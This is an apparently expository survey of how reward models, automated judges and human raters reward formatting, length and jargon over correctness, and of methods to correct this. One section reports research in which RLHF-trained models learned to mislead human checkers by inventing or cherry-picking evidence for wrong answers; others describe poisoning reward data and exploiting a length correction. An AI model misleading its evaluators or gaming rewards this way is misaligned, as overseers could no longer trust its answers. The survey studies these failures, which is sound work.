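All five models favored bold text, but their preferences for emoji and links varied. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, prefers lists more strongly than the original does. No people judged these pairs, so the test can't show how far the models' preferences differ from people's. Removing a link may also remove useful information.

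These percentages also make the preferences look stronger than they may be. A person with a slight liking for bold text might choose it in 55 of 100 otherwise identical pairs. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so if it has learned to add a hundredth of a point for bold, it will choose bold in all 100. A win rate of 98% shows that the model nearly always favors the same format, but not whether the bonus is large enough to affect its choice when one answer is better.

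It takes little data to create such a bonus. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model after removing every pair that contained a list, and it chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the two answers differed only in that the preferred one had a list. The figure rose to 71.5% when these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7% (a few hundred pairs). For bold text, adding 0.7% of such pairs raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

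This was a deliberate attack, though. In every added pair, the response with the list was preferred and the two responses differed in nothing else, and the rest of the data had no lists that could have offset the effect. In ordinary data, a few hundred pairs with lists would contain many other differences and some votes against the list, so they would probably have less effect.

### Comparing people and reward models on the same pairs

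Bharadwaj and colleagues had people and reward models judge the same pairs of answers. They tested length, structure (mainly lists) and jargon, along with flattery and vagueness, which have more to do with what an answer claims than with how it is presented.

For each of the three presentation features, GPT-4o answered 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. It then used Reber and colleagues' double-rewriting method to produce one version of each answer with the feature and one without. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

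The researchers used two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority

A model can match people's skew and still have high miscalibration. If people and the model each choose jargon in 20 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair, both have a skew of 20%, but they disagree on 40 pairs, so the model's miscalibration is 40%. Choosing at random would give a miscalibration of about 50%.

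People chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time, while four reward models chose it 47.5% of the time on average. The models did not favor jargon overall, but they did not share people's dislike of it. Their miscalibration was above 50%, no better than chance. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, and the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time.

The reward models agreed with people most on structure. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority on only 12.6% of pairs. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because two judges who each chose structure at random 89.5% of the time would disagree on only about 19% of pairs. Still, people share the models' preference for structure, so if it confounds ratings of reasoning, it affects human ratings too.

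Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues say the features are nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's. The difference in sign seems more important, since people on average mildly disliked the features that the model tended to reward.

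### Where the preference for jargon came from

To see what the reward models might have learned from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from their training data. When only one answer was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. (They treat these as human choices, though the collection combines several datasets built in different ways.)

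The training data and the controlled pairs show the same direction of preference for structure but opposite preferences for jargon. The answer with jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training data, but only about a fifth of the time when people compared two versions of one answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon stands out more when little else differs. Another possibility is that answers with jargon win in ordinary pairs because they are often more detailed or more accurate. The reward model would then have learned a confound, even if no rater liked jargon.

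Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon makes explanations more satisfying only when they are circular. People's dislike of jargon in the controlled pairs fits this finding, since GPT-4o's answers to everyday questions probably have few gaps for jargon to fill.

### Retraining on altered answers

If reward models score a feature highly because it appears more often in chosen answers, adding pairs in which it appears in rejected answers should weaken that preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these *counterfactual pairs* for each feature, and mixed in some ordinary pairs when the feature was structure or jargon.

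Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The average hides large differences between features:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
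| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from vagueness and jargon. For length, the models chose the longer version less often but agreed with people about as often as before, so they may not have learned *which* long answers people dislike. For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though with 100 pairs that could be chance.

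We would expect a rise from this method because the losing answer in every counterfactual pair has the feature. The reward model can therefore learn that the feature is bad, rather than the intended lesson that it doesn't make up for a worse answer. Penalizing jargon brings the model closer to human preferences because people dislike jargon in these answers, but penalizing structure moves it further away because they like structure. Adding the feature to chosen answers as well would teach the model to be closer to indifferent to it.

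Efforts to stop reward models from favoring long answers can go too far, so newer models may favor short ones instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect solution and a correct one in two lengths, averaging 171 and 477 words. An older reward model picked the correct solution much more often when it was long. Several of the newest models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage wordiness, picked it more often when it was short, and sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one. A small language model wrote the long versions, however, and any mistakes it added would also have lowered their scores.

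All five reward models still penalized hesitant wording. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it had the hedge.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

A reward model's biases matter most when a developer uses its scores to select answers. The simplest method is *best-of-N*, in which a language model generates N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one.

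Suppose the quality and formatting of answers vary independently, each following a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model counts formatting half as much as quality:

reward = quality + ½ × formatting

The highest of 16 random draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77. If the reward measured quality alone, the best of 16 answers would therefore be 1.77 standard deviations above average in quality. The biased reward has a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118, so the winning reward averages 1.77 × 1.118, or about 1.97. Quality accounts for 1/1.25 = 80% of the variance in reward and the formatting term for the other 20%, and they share the winner's lead in the same proportions:

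quality = 0.8 × 1.97 ≈ 1.58

½ × formatting = 0.2 × 1.97 ≈ 0.39, so formatting ≈ 0.79

The developer still gets much better answers than average, but loses about a tenth of the possible gain in quality. The change in formatting is easier to see. If the model adds a table whenever formatting is more than one standard deviation above average, 16% of its ordinary answers have a table, compared with about 41% of the selected ones. The extra tables don't come with better reasoning, because formatting and reasoning quality are independent in this example.

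Given two random answers, the reward model in the example would choose the more heavily formatted one about 65% of the time. This bias is not extreme, and it is close to the 65.5% for structured answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' training data.

### How training turns a lean into a habit

Developers can also use the scores to train the language model itself, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behavior. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive how this training affects any feature of the answers. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

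If tables add the same bonus δ to the reward of any answer, it follows that

new odds of a table = old odds × exp(β × δ)

Suppose people choose the answer with a table 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that learns this exactly gives tables a bonus of ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If the original model uses tables in 20% of its answers, the trained one uses them in 27% when β is 1, 65% when β is 5 and 94% when β is 10. At a β of 10, the trained model almost always writes a table, even though the reward model matches people's preference exactly. Singhal and colleagues' standard penalty corresponds to a β of 25, although real training stops well short of the optimum these figures assume.

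Two conditions limit the effect. If the original model never writes tables, training won't introduce them, because this kind of training only reweights answers that the model might already give. A majority for tables also doesn't guarantee a bonus. Shapira and colleagues show that the bonus depends on the average of the log-odds, in which a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. If tables win 60% of the votes in nine out of ten comparisons and 1% in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and training makes tables rarer.

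Shapira and colleagues tested their account on flattery rather than formatting. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts in which a user stated a false belief, reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as their account predicts.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that formatting behaves the same way. They used four reward models to rank answers from a Llama model that already tended to use lists and bold text, then trained the Llama model on the rankings. It used both more often after training with each reward model, even one whose own training data had contained neither. The increase was larger when the Llama model kept writing new answers for the reward model to rank during training than when it learned from a single fixed batch.

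### Approval without correctness

These experiments track particular features of answers, but a developer also needs to know whether training on human judgments makes answers more correct or only more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured correctness and persuasiveness separately. They trained small models on reading questions and programming problems, with rewards based on human judgments or designed to imitate them, and had people check the answers under time limits. After training, people approved a larger share of the answers, including a larger share of the wrong ones, but the share of correct answers barely rose.

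The trained models changed the substance of their answers as well as improving the layout. On the reading questions, they invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when models are trained to win approval, but it provides little evidence about the effects of tables or length.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on how far even that result extends in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that it had cut the reading passages so short that more than 85% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model never saw the passages. Because the language model usually couldn't know the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

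Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the reading experiments with full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. In this version, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the part with human judges, so it is unknown whether people would have found the wrong answers more convincing. They also accept that, in general, training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people.

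Hiding the passage from the reward model is an unrealistic way to train a model to answer reading questions, but a rater who can't follow a proof is in a similar position and can reward only how convincing the proof looks.

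## Correcting reward models and automated judges for presentation

Developers can correct for presentation by adjusting the scores a reward model or automated judge gives. They can also act earlier, by changing the reward model's training method, its training data, or the judge's instructions. In each case they have to decide which features count as presentation and how much those features should affect the scores.

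### Adjusting the scores

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the win rate. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 64%, and telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%.

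Their correction is a regression on the judge's verdicts, similar to the style control that Arena later applied to human votes:

P(judge prefers the model's answer) = logistic(model + length + instruction)

Here logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model term is the model's general advantage or disadvantage against GPT-4 Turbo, and the instruction term adjusts for how hard each instruction is. The length term is

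length = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

where φ is a weight estimated for each model. The tanh function levels off, so the first standard deviation of extra length counts for much more than the second (0.76 for one, 0.96 for two). To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions.

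Suppose that for one instruction the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, φ is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. (These numbers are invented.)

with the length term: logistic(−0.4 + 0.76) = 59%

without it: logistic(−0.4) = 40%

The judge would probably prefer this answer, but the regression predicts that it would lose if both answers were equally long.

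With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate is 52% when it gives as much detail as possible and 42% when it is concise. A concise answer may leave out something useful, so the remaining gap isn't necessarily a fault in the correction.

The regression can't separate losses caused by short answers from losses caused by bad ones, and a developer could exploit this. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A simpler correction, which averages a model's win rates on its longer and shorter answers, was far easier to exploit.

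Controlling for length also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Even a significant increase would be hard to interpret, because length also affects Arena votes. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its users may focus on surface features.

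Suppose a given amount of extra length adds 0.3 to an answer's log-odds of winning with people and 1.0 with the judge. Removing the judge's entire length bonus shrinks the gap between them from 0.7 to 0.3, so agreement improves even though the correction overshoots. In this simple picture, agreement improves whenever people's preference for length is less than half as strong as the judge's. The rise to 0.98 therefore suggests that the judge favored length more than Arena's voters did. It doesn't show that length should have zero weight, or that either ranking measures correctness. A judge that recognized every correct answer might agree with Arena less, if voters sometimes reward length for its own sake.

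Developers can calibrate a reward model in a similar way after training it. They score a large sample of answers, estimate the average reward at each length, and subtract the trend:

corrected reward = reward − (average reward at that length − average reward overall)

For example, suppose the average reward rises by 0.4 for every 100 words and the average answer has 200 words. A 300-word answer scores 2.0 and a 100-word answer scores 1.5. After the correction they score 1.6 and 1.9, so the shorter answer ranks higher. Calibration needs no retraining, but like style control it can penalize longer answers that are actually better. Dubois and colleagues suggested applying their regression to rewards like this but didn't test it.

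### Changing what the model learns

Another approach is to give the reward model somewhere else to put its preference for length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two has to predict which answer people chose. The training penalty also includes three other terms:

|correlation of the quality output with length| − correlation of the length output with length + overlap between the two outputs

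Minimizing this loss pushes the correlation with length toward zero for the quality output and toward one for the length output. The overlap term encourages the two outputs to draw on different features of the text. Developers discard the length output when they use the reward model to train a language model.

In tests on human preference pairs, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while overall accuracy barely changed (70.1% to 69.2%). The accuracy figures look less tidy when split by which answer people chose:

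| Pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| People chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| People chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN still picked the longer answer in most pairs of both kinds. One possible reason is that the training penalty measures correlation over a batch of answers to many different prompts. A reward can have no correlation with length across the batch and still favor the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Another possible reason is that the longer answers often had better content, which a good reward model should reward. Chen and colleagues also had eight students compare models trained with ODIN to models trained with an ordinary reward model, at similar average answer lengths. The students preferred the ODIN models, so the method did more than shorten answers.

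Some developers skip the reward model and use *direct preference optimization*, which trains the language model on preference pairs directly. The method treats the change in an answer's probability as its reward:

h = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, added a length term to the usual loss:

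loss = −log logistic(h_chosen − h_rejected + α × (length_chosen − length_rejected))

When the chosen answer is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the preference, so the model learns less from that pair. When the chosen answer is shorter, the model learns more. At the start of training, h is zero for every answer because the model hasn't changed yet. With α at 0.01, a pair then gets a weight of 0.27 if its chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Without the length term, both pairs would get 0.5.

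The language models were small, with 2.8 billion parameters. Models trained without the length term gave answers about twice as long as those in the training data. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, models trained with the term had win rates up to 20% higher than models trained without it whose answers had the same average length.

Park and colleagues also looked at where the preference for length came from. On the training pairs, the reward h had little or no correlation with length, but on answers the trained model wrote itself, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in h. A calibration trend fitted to the training pairs would therefore have subtracted almost nothing. Simple length penalties have a related problem, according to Chen and colleagues, because the relationship between reward and length keeps changing as training changes the answers. A developer would have to refit the correction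 on the model's latest answers.

A later method, in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), changes how training computes an answer's likelihood instead of adding a penalty. Its answers scored better than those from existing methods, especially on reasoning, and were 10% to 40% shorter. Some of the length that ordinary training adds therefore doesn't seem to improve reasoning.

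All these methods require someone to name the unwanted feature in advance. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method may help only with length. A length penalty also lowers a proof's score as much for necessary steps as for padding of the same length, and α has no obviously correct value.

### Changing the training data

To deal with features nobody has listed, researchers have tried to build training pairs in which presentation can't predict the winner. The counterfactual pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for retraining each target a known feature. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, instead reused existing answers with the wrong questions. If the original data include pairs of answers about the car problem and about exercise, the method adds pairs like these:

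| Question | First answer | Second answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car problem | Either answer about the car | Either answer about exercise | First answer wins |
| Car problem | Chosen answer about exercise | Rejected answer about exercise | Tie |

Suppose the chosen answer about exercise has bold text. In the added pairs, it loses to any answer about the car and ties with the plain answer about exercise. Bold text, length, emoji and any other feature that doesn't depend on the question then predict the winner less well.

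Liu and colleagues tested this by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data. An ordinary reward model learned to favor answers with this opening, but RRM was much less affected. RRM also reduces the preference for long answers without anyone specifying length as a bias to correct. The highest-scoring of eight answers averaged 3,072 characters with the ordinary model and 1,770 with RRM.

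The method assumes that features independent of the question are irrelevant to quality, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on the question and does affect its quality. If someone asks about exercise and gets two proofs about odd squares, one sound and one flawed, the method labels them a tie. That may be right for the person who asked, but it doesn't train the reward model to distinguish sound proofs from flawed ones. The method could also fail to remove a preference for formatting. A reward model could learn to ignore bold text when both answers are off topic and still reward it when both are on topic, because the added labels never contradict that rule.

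On the RewardBench test, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, which raised the error rate on those questions by nearly three-quarters. Liu and colleagues suspect that irrelevant features affect mathematics and code less, and suggest rewarding correct final answers there instead. The tied pairs seem to add little, since a language model trained without them did slightly better on one automated test and slightly worse on another.

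Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, propose a successor called Crome. A language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one of those qualities better or worse. For the car problem, it might turn a correct solution into one that averages the two speeds. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. As in RRM, it also sees pairs of answers attached to unrelated questions, with tie labels. The penalty for a tied pair is

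−½ × [log logistic(difference in reward) + log logistic(−difference in reward)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM using three language models and two kinds of reward model. In all six comparisons, Crome had higher average accuracy on RewardBench and did better on reasoning. It also chose correct solutions to school mathematics problems more often, which is stronger evidence because a computer can check the answers. But it did worse than RRM on the harder chat questions in three of the six comparisons. RRM beat an ordinary reward model on reasoning in five of the six, so its earlier loss may have come from the particular training data.

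A further test changed answers without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With the largest of the three language models, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 such changes, but its accuracy was still about 20% lower than on the original answers, compared with about 22% lower for RRM. Training against irrelevant features in general has so far removed only a small part of the problem.

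Crome needs a good list of relevant features, which a language model supplies, but no list of irrelevant ones. If the list includes "clarity", the language model may improve clarity by adding headers, and the reward model will then learn to reward headers. Srivastava and colleagues expect such side effects and rely on the tied pairs to offset them. In their mathematical argument that the method works, they also assume that qualities like accuracy don't affect features like length. This assumption fails for proofs, since supplying a missing step makes a proof longer.

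### Changing the judge's instructions

Most people who use automated judges can't retrain them but can change their instructions. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested nine ways of changing the instructions or combining several verdicts, on five judges from 2024 and 2025. To measure formatting bias, Soumik used 50 pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, each shown in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so it is 0 for a judge with no preference and 1 for a judge that always chooses markdown.

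| Judge | Formatting bias, all questions | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.45 |

In mathematics, two of the judges chose markdown in all 20 comparisons. Soumik acknowledges that they may be responding to a real advantage in readability for technical answers. None of the pairs compared a right answer with a wrong one, so the scores don't show whether markdown makes the judges more likely to miss errors.

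Two annotators, one of them Soumik, judged 30 of the pairs to find out whether people share the preference. They chose markdown 57% of the time. Four of the five automated judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it about as often as the annotators. Soumik concludes that the four judges' preference is bias.

That human baseline comes from only two annotators, who can't represent readers in general. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. A judge that gives nearly the same verdict every time can also turn a slight preference into a rate close to 100%, as reward models do. The comparison is also uneven because the judges could declare a tie. Llama called about a quarter of the pairs ties and chose markdown in nearly all the rest, so its 73% is less close to the human figure than it looks.

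Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced formatting bias the most. Claude's bias score fell from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, so a large bias remained. Step-by-step reasoning also raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on a set of adversarial pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. The other judges improved by a few points or not at all.

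Another strategy had the judge reason step by step, apply a scoring rubric, and compare the answers twice, in opposite orders. On ordinary chatbot answers, this raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain in the study, but its formatting bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who chose a strategy by its agreement with human votes would have picked this one and missed the remaining bias.

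### A plain right answer against a polished wrong one

To check whether a correction has worked, a developer needs pairs in which the better answer doesn't also look better. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built such a test, *RM-Bench*, from chat, mathematics, code and safety questions. They had GPT-4o produce correct and incorrect answers to the mathematics and code questions, then made three versions of each answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine combinations per question.

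In one example, a reward model scored answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

The table shows how often four reward models scored the correct answer higher, averaged over all four subjects. Random choice would give 50%.

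| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Incorrect answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. In mathematics, when the incorrect solution was more elaborate, it scored the correct solution higher only 28.4% of the time. These models are now old. The concise solutions are summaries written by GPT-4o, which may have left out steps, so lower scores for them could have been partly justified.

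SOLAR showed the opposite pattern and did best when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. A model that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% in the last column and 0% in the first, so SOLAR's lead in the last column doesn't show that it is the most resistant to presentation. A model unaffected by style would score about the same in all three columns. Developers who correct for presentation should therefore look at the gap between the outer columns as well as the accuracy in the middle one. Fein and colleagues found the same kind of over-correction in newer reward models.

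Liu and colleagues also tested whether separate scores for correctness and verbosity solve the problem. They used the Nemotron model, which provides both. Its correctness scores separated good answers from bad ones on safety questions, but in mathematics and code the scores for correct and incorrect answers largely overlapped. Unlike Nemotron, ODIN removes the correlation with length, but neither design enables a reward model to check a calculation.

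The cat example suggests two ways to get the right ranking. A developer can shrink the 0.19 that the reward model gives for the extra clause, as length penalties and tied pairs do, or increase the 0.01 that it gives for the correct word, which is what Crome's rewritten answers are meant to do. Increasing the reward for correctness has an advantage when nobody knows all the features that might sway the score, because a reward model that gives a lot for correct steps can add a little for tables and still rank most solutions correctly.

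### Rubrics and checkable answers

Scoring answers against a rubric, or list of criteria, can also give correctness more weight, but the effect depends largely on how specific the criteria are. Judges using Soumik's rubric scored accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5. Used alone, the rubric changed agreement with human votes by between −1 and +2 percentage points, which could be chance. On the adversarial pairs, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. A judge can easily give an answer high marks for completeness and depth just because it is long.

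A rubric for the car problem could instead ask whether the solution finds a total time of three hours and divides 120 km by it. Neither formatted version of the wrong solution would get these points. Soumik didn't test rubrics this specific. Their writer must know the solution and allow for other valid methods, and a judge might still give credit for a step that the answer mentions but never uses.

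Checking only the final answer removes the influence of presentation, provided that a computer can extract the answer reliably. But a solution that reaches the correct answer of 40 km/h by averaging 30 and 60 and subtracting 5 "for the time lost turning round" would get full reward, as would a correct solution that nobody could follow. In formal mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof, but someone first has to write the proof in a formal language and make sure that it states the intended theorem. For most written arguments, developers still depend on a person or a model to judge whether the steps support the conclusion.

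## Designing human review so that appearance counts for less

Organizers of human review can reduce the influence of presentation by changing what raters see, which questions they answer or who does the rating. Each change usually takes more time or money. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but mostly on explanations and factual answers rather than proofs.

### One format for every answer

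Software can strip bolding and header markup from every answer at almost no expense, and Soumik recommends normalizing the format this way before automated judges compare answers. The answers still differ in length and wording, so some researchers also have a language model rewrite them all in one style.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals by experts with proposals by a language model, and standardized their format and style. The experts and the model used the same template, from the problem statement to a fallback plan, and a model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. Si checked every human-written proposal by hand to make sure the rewrite had kept its content. In a small test, experts who tried to pick out the AI proposals were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

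That check matters even more for a proof, where changing one sign can fix or break the argument. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) reports both effects in a related task, in which a model reworded mathematics problems before solving them. Some rewrites spelled out a hidden condition and turned a wrong answer into a right one, while others compressed the problem so much that they lost a necessary quantity. A prompt that kept the original phrasing and length did less harm, so a rewriter of solutions should probably not shorten them either.

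Reber and colleagues describe an easy way to check whether rewriting an answer has changed more than its format. The answer is rewritten into the new format and back again, and a reward model scores it before and after. If the scores differ, the rewriter has changed something besides the format. But a changed sign in an equation might not affect the score, so someone still has to compare the steps.

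Organizers can avoid rewriting answers by asking for one format from the start. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, told ChatGPT to answer in one paragraph of at most 180 words, because its default answers had ranged from 48 to 213 words and some had lists. For a hard calculation, though, a word limit might make the model leave out steps.

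A common format also removes formatting that helps readers, such as the column of travel times in the car problem, and it gives raters a text that users will never see. An organizer could ask raters to judge correctness on the standardized text and satisfaction on the original.

### Asking about correctness separately

Kim and colleagues' experiment shows why a satisfaction rating can't replace a verdict on correctness. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an imaginary AI, which was wrong half the time. When the answer included an explanation but no sources, people rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 if the answer was right and 5.51 if it was wrong.

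Asking raters about correctness doesn't help if they can't judge it. In a study by Kim and colleagues, people agreed with 78% of the right answers and 83% of the wrong ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible.

Raters with relevant training may do better. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three computer science graduate students compared answers with and without superficial additions, such as an appeal to authority. They rated facts, logic, completeness and overall quality separately, and the additions changed each rating by at most 0.3 points on average on a five-point scale. The overall rating was as stable as the others, so the students might have resisted the additions even if they had not rated each quality separately.

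Separate questions at least let the organizer see why a rater preferred an answer. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), annotators compared pairs in which one answer had something that looked like a citation. They recorded whether the two answers were equivalent, whether the citation added facts, and whether it could affect preference without affecting correctness. If a rater calls two answers equivalent but still prefers the one with the citation, the organizer knows not to count that vote as evidence about reasoning.

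### One answer or two, and work before scoring

Irrelevant neuroscience in explanations swayed people more when they compared the explanations side by side, which is a reason to show raters one answer at a time. But seeing two answers together can expose an error, since a rater who sees 45 km/h in one solution and 40 km/h in the other knows that at least one is wrong. Scores for single answers also depend on each rater's own standards. A reasonable but untested compromise is to ask for a yes-or-no verdict on each answer alone and then a preference between the two, which takes three judgments instead of one.

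The organizer can also give raters a task to do before they score a solution. Follow-up questions and writing one's own explanation each removed about half of the advantage that jargon gave circular explanations. For the car problem, a rater could first write down how long each leg took. Someone has to write such a question for every problem, and a question aimed at a known error makes the test easier than real review. A general instruction, such as "Explain why the step you trust least is true", would work for any solution, but it takes more of the rater's time.

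*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether splitting up an argument and requesting evidence are worth the time they take. One group would review a whole argument at once, a second would check small pieces against fixed evidence, and a third would check small pieces and request evidence as needed. All groups would have the same total time, including time spent choosing questions. The main measure would be how many false claims people accept and how many true ones they reject, because people might accept fewer false claims just by becoming stricter, as they seemed to with two-sided explanations.

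Choosing raters who know the subject is the most expensive option. Neuroscience experts weren't impressed by irrelevant neuroscience, but practicing lawyers' votes shifted when the weaker answer was made longer. Si and colleagues required reviewers to have published at a major AI venue and paid $25 for each of 298 reviews, or about $7,450 in total. An organizer with less money could send experts a random sample and use their verdicts to estimate how often the other raters are wrong.

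### Sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues also tested whether links to sources helped. The last column below is d′, the measure of discrimination, calculated from their acceptance rates. A negative value means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
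| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept answers in general. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is what an organizer wants. People still accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

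Participants who clicked the links were right more often than those who didn't (60% against 49%) and took about twice as long (2.1 minutes against 1.1). They chose to click, so they may have been more careful to begin with. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Fake links might do harm, because links can impress people who don't open them. Several participants said answers with sources seemed more credible.

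People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, and people agreed with those 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil included the claim that the country has more than two-thirds of South America's people, but then gave populations of 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so differences between the questions might explain some of the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect contradictions and highlight them for readers. That seems promising for long solutions, where a reader may have forgotten an earlier line.

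### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also try to make solutions easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right made its solutions hard for people to judge. Late in training, many were unintelligible even when the answer was correct.

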